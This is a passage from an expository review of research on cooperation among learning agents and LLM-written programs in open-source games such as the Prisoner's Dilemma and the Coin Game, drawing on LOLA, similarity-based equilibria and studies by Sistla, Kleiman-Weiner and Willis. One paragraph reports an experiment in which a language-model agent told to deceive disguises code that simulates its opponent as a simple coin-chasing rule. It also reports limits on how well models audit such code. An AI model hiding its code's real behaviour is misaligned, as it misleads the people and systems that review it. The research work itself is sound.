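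The outcome depended heavily on how large a step each learner assumed its opponent would take next. When the assumed step was about three times the real one, mutual cooperation was almost guaranteed after 1,000 steps. When it was much too small, the learners defected, as simple learners do. When it was much too large, cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome. With an accurate estimate, both learners averaged about 1.9 on the payoff scale used here, where full cooperation earns 2.

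The same algorithms did worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Some learners led their opponents to always swerve. When two learners used a cruder approximation and looked far ahead, both learned to drive straight on, which is the worst outcome for each.

Selection has no counterpart to this anticipation, because whether a mutant spreads depends on its current payoff and not on how it will affect later mutations.

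### Cooperating with similar policies

A learning algorithm can't gradually improve a program toward matching one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because a program that almost matches earns no more than one that is completely different. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that respond to degrees of similarity. Each policy sees only a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ.

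In the simplest example, a policy cooperates if the difference between the two players' thresholds, plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, is no higher than the policy's own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and earn 2 on the payoffs used here. If Anne lowers hers to 0.9, she cooperates 80% of the time and Bob 90%, so she earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. Neither player gains by deviating from a threshold of 1, and a small difference between the policies causes only a small loss of cooperation.

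But players can still get stuck in a poor agreement. If both thresholds are 0.5, the players cooperate half the time and earn 1. This is an equilibrium because a player who raised the threshold alone would only make the opponent cooperate less. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, such policies can sustain the same range of outcomes as programs with full access to each other's source code. They also proved that the best equilibria of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma give both players the same payoff under certain conditions, including that a policy's copy looks at least as similar to it as any other policy does. These conditions exclude the unequal bargains that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

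One experiment tested whether learners could find these equilibria in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma built so that cooperating is a difficult skill. Each policy was a neural network with 8,964 parameters. The closer its output was to one target function, the more it cooperated, and the closer it was to another, the more it defected. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The players took turns improving their policies by gradient steps while the other player's policy stayed fixed.

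When the networks started with random parameters, all 26 runs failed, and the average payoff was −5.26. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem. A policy benefits from cooperating with similar policies only if its opponent does so too. Against any other opponent, the best reply is to defect.

They then trained each policy separately before the players met. This pretraining rewarded a policy for doing well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies, which taught it to cooperate with the copy and defect against the others. After that, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

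During pretraining, each policy often met a copy of itself, whereas a rare mutant in a large population seldom does unless similar individuals tend to meet. The policies cooperated almost fully when pretraining ended, but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began to adapt to each other.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tried 128 combinations of settings for LOLA without pretraining. With the best combination, 12 of 20 further runs ended in partial cooperation, but the cooperation lasted throughout the final 5,000 steps in only five of those. Hutter's learners had only four probabilities to adjust, one of which already controlled whether to simulate the opponent. Anticipating the opponent's learning seems much less reliable when a network first has to learn what cooperation is and how to make it conditional.

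### How strongly players must respond

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculated when simple gradient learners will move towards cooperation. In their model, player *i* chooses a number θᵢ, and the two players cooperate with probabilities

*p*₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and *p*₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's cooperation responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, neither player's action depends on the other's parameter.

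With the payoffs used here, player 1 earns 3*p*₂ − *p*₁. When θ₁ rises, this payoff changes at the rate

3γ*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)

The first term is player 1's gain from the other player's additional cooperation, and the second is its loss from its own additional cooperation. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, the rate is *p*(1 − *p*)(3γ − 1). Selfish learners therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below.

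For other payoffs, let *T* be the payoff for exploiting, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited. Learners that start by cooperating about half the time become more cooperative if γ exceeds

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, this gives 2/6, or 1/3, the same threshold as for responsiveness in Hutter's model and for assortment when CooperateBots invade. In each case, cooperating has to bring enough cooperation in return to make up for the payoff lost by not defecting.

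Todorov and colleagues tested the formula in four games, with 100 values of γ and 20 random starts for each. The learners switched from defection to cooperation very close to the predicted values of γ. For their Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7.

However, learners can settle on cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7, parameters must lie between −5 and 5, and both players have reached 5. With the payoffs used here, each earns almost exactly 2. If one player switches to −4.25, it cooperates only 32% of the time while the other still cooperates 88% of the time, and its payoff rises to 2.33. A gradient learner doesn't find this switch because small steps away from 5 slightly reduce its payoff, but a single large mutation could. With this range of parameters, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when γ reaches about 0.84. Todorov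 and colleagues found the same problem in their own game, where full cooperation was an equilibrium at a γ of 1.5 but not at 0.7.

The players in this model can't choose γ, so it doesn't explain where responsiveness comes from. Todorov and colleagues therefore also tested players that learned their own response rules:

*pᵢ* = σ(αθᵢ + βθⱼ + *h*)

Here *j* is the other player, and *h* is the output of a small neural network designed not to affect the initial direction of learning. The ratio β/α replaces γ. Networks that started with α = 1 and β = 1.5, well above the threshold, reached the same high payoffs as players with a fixed cooperative rule. Networks that started with α and β both at zero didn't reliably learn to cooperate. Each of these results comes from five runs.

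This may be because, in the model, a player's θ affects what the opponent does but its β doesn't. Raising β can only change the player's own level of cooperation, so a selfish learner has no reason to become more responsive. Networks that start out responsive can reach cooperation before they lose their responsiveness, partly because the learning rate for θ was 20 times that for α and β.

### Programs written by language models

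Language models can write new code, including code that tests the text of an opponent's program, whereas gradient learners can only tune a program whose general form someone has already chosen. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner studied how the models use this ability.

In their main experiment, two agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds. Each program received its own source code and its opponent's. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's program, and wrote new programs. Each run had ten such rounds of writing, and every pairing of agents had ten runs. The agents received one of three objectives:

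- *Payoff maximisers* had to maximise their own score.
- *Cooperative maximisers* had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- *Deceptive maximisers* could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose 2.

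A reader can misunderstand what a program does even with its complete code. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move while making its code look like a simple rule for chasing coins. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked 12 language models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all names in the code were scrambled. Deceptive programs could exploit such mistakes, but the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents.

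Programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round of writing, and much less afterwards. From the second round on, the agents had already seen an earlier version of the opponent's program and could write a response to it into their own next program. About 90% of the later programs clearly reacted to the opponent's previous program. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents also found that simple variants of Tit-for-Tat worked well using only past moves, and their programs became simpler. Much of the cooperation in this experiment may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't need readable code.

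Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied selection by calculating the average payoff of each type of agent against every other type and putting these averages into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over the population. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, either all cooperative maximisers or all deceptive maximisers, and the starting mixture determined which one the population reached.

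Selection acted on the three objectives, not on individual programs. A successful objective increased its share, but successful programs did not leave copies of themselves, and the average payoffs stayed fixed. The calculation therefore shows which instructions people might adopt if they copied whoever was doing best with Kimi-K2. It can't show whether a particular cooperative program would spread, resist mutants or survive copying errors.

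In another of their experiments, two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs clearly didn't need identical texts to cooperate. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on rules such as Tit-for-Tat, so it isn't clear how much comparing code contributed.

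### Strategies that see only past moves

Other experiments with language models leave out source code, which gives some idea of how much cooperation depends on it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The strategies could react only to earlier moves. The models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompting methods. One method described the game directly, another asked the model to criticise and improve its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation.

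Willis and colleagues then ran Moran processes with 12 players until all of them had the same attitude. Each player inherited only an attitude, and for every match it drew at random one of the 25 strategies written for it. Selection therefore again acted on the attitudes people had asked for, not on particular programs.

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, with the range across the three ways of prompting. A balanced population starts with four players of each attitude, and an aggressive majority starts with eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

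| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noisy | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
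| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| **Chance alone** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In balanced populations without noise, the cooperative attitude won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt in the 2026 study, and the neutral attitude narrowly won the other two. Cooperative and neutral strategies often behaved almost identically, however, which makes this count less informative. With the direct prompt, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in about 99% of rounds, and each attitude took over in about 49% of runs, so drift mostly determined which of the two won. The low success rate of aggressive strategies is stronger evidence that selection favoured cooperation.

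Noise made aggressive strategies more successful for all 12 combinations in balanced populations. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides exploitation, because a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Asking a model to improve its own strategy also tended to help aggressive strategies, mostly by making them more willing to cooperate.

The models differed considerably, but it is hard to say why. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences in programming skill may have affected the results. The two Google models also differed from each other.

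These experiments show that language models readily write strategies that cooperate without reading the other player's code when the same two players meet for many rounds. The experiments provide little evidence about the one-shot game, where there are no past moves to react to.

Reciprocity is also harder in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three many-player games. The models wrote strategies under either selfish or collective instructions. Each of 512 simulated users could copy another user's choice of model and instructions, and was more likely to do so if that user had earned more.

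In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions. These groups achieved only 4–23% of the possible gain in total payoff, measured from the worst possible outcome to the best, while groups of four achieved 57–91%. Willis, Zhao and colleagues think small groups did better because some consisted entirely of users with collective instructions, who earned enough to attract imitators.

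The incentives also differed between group sizes. One of the games doubles each player's contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of their contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Because players saw only how many others had cooperated, they couldn't punish a defector without also punishing everyone else.
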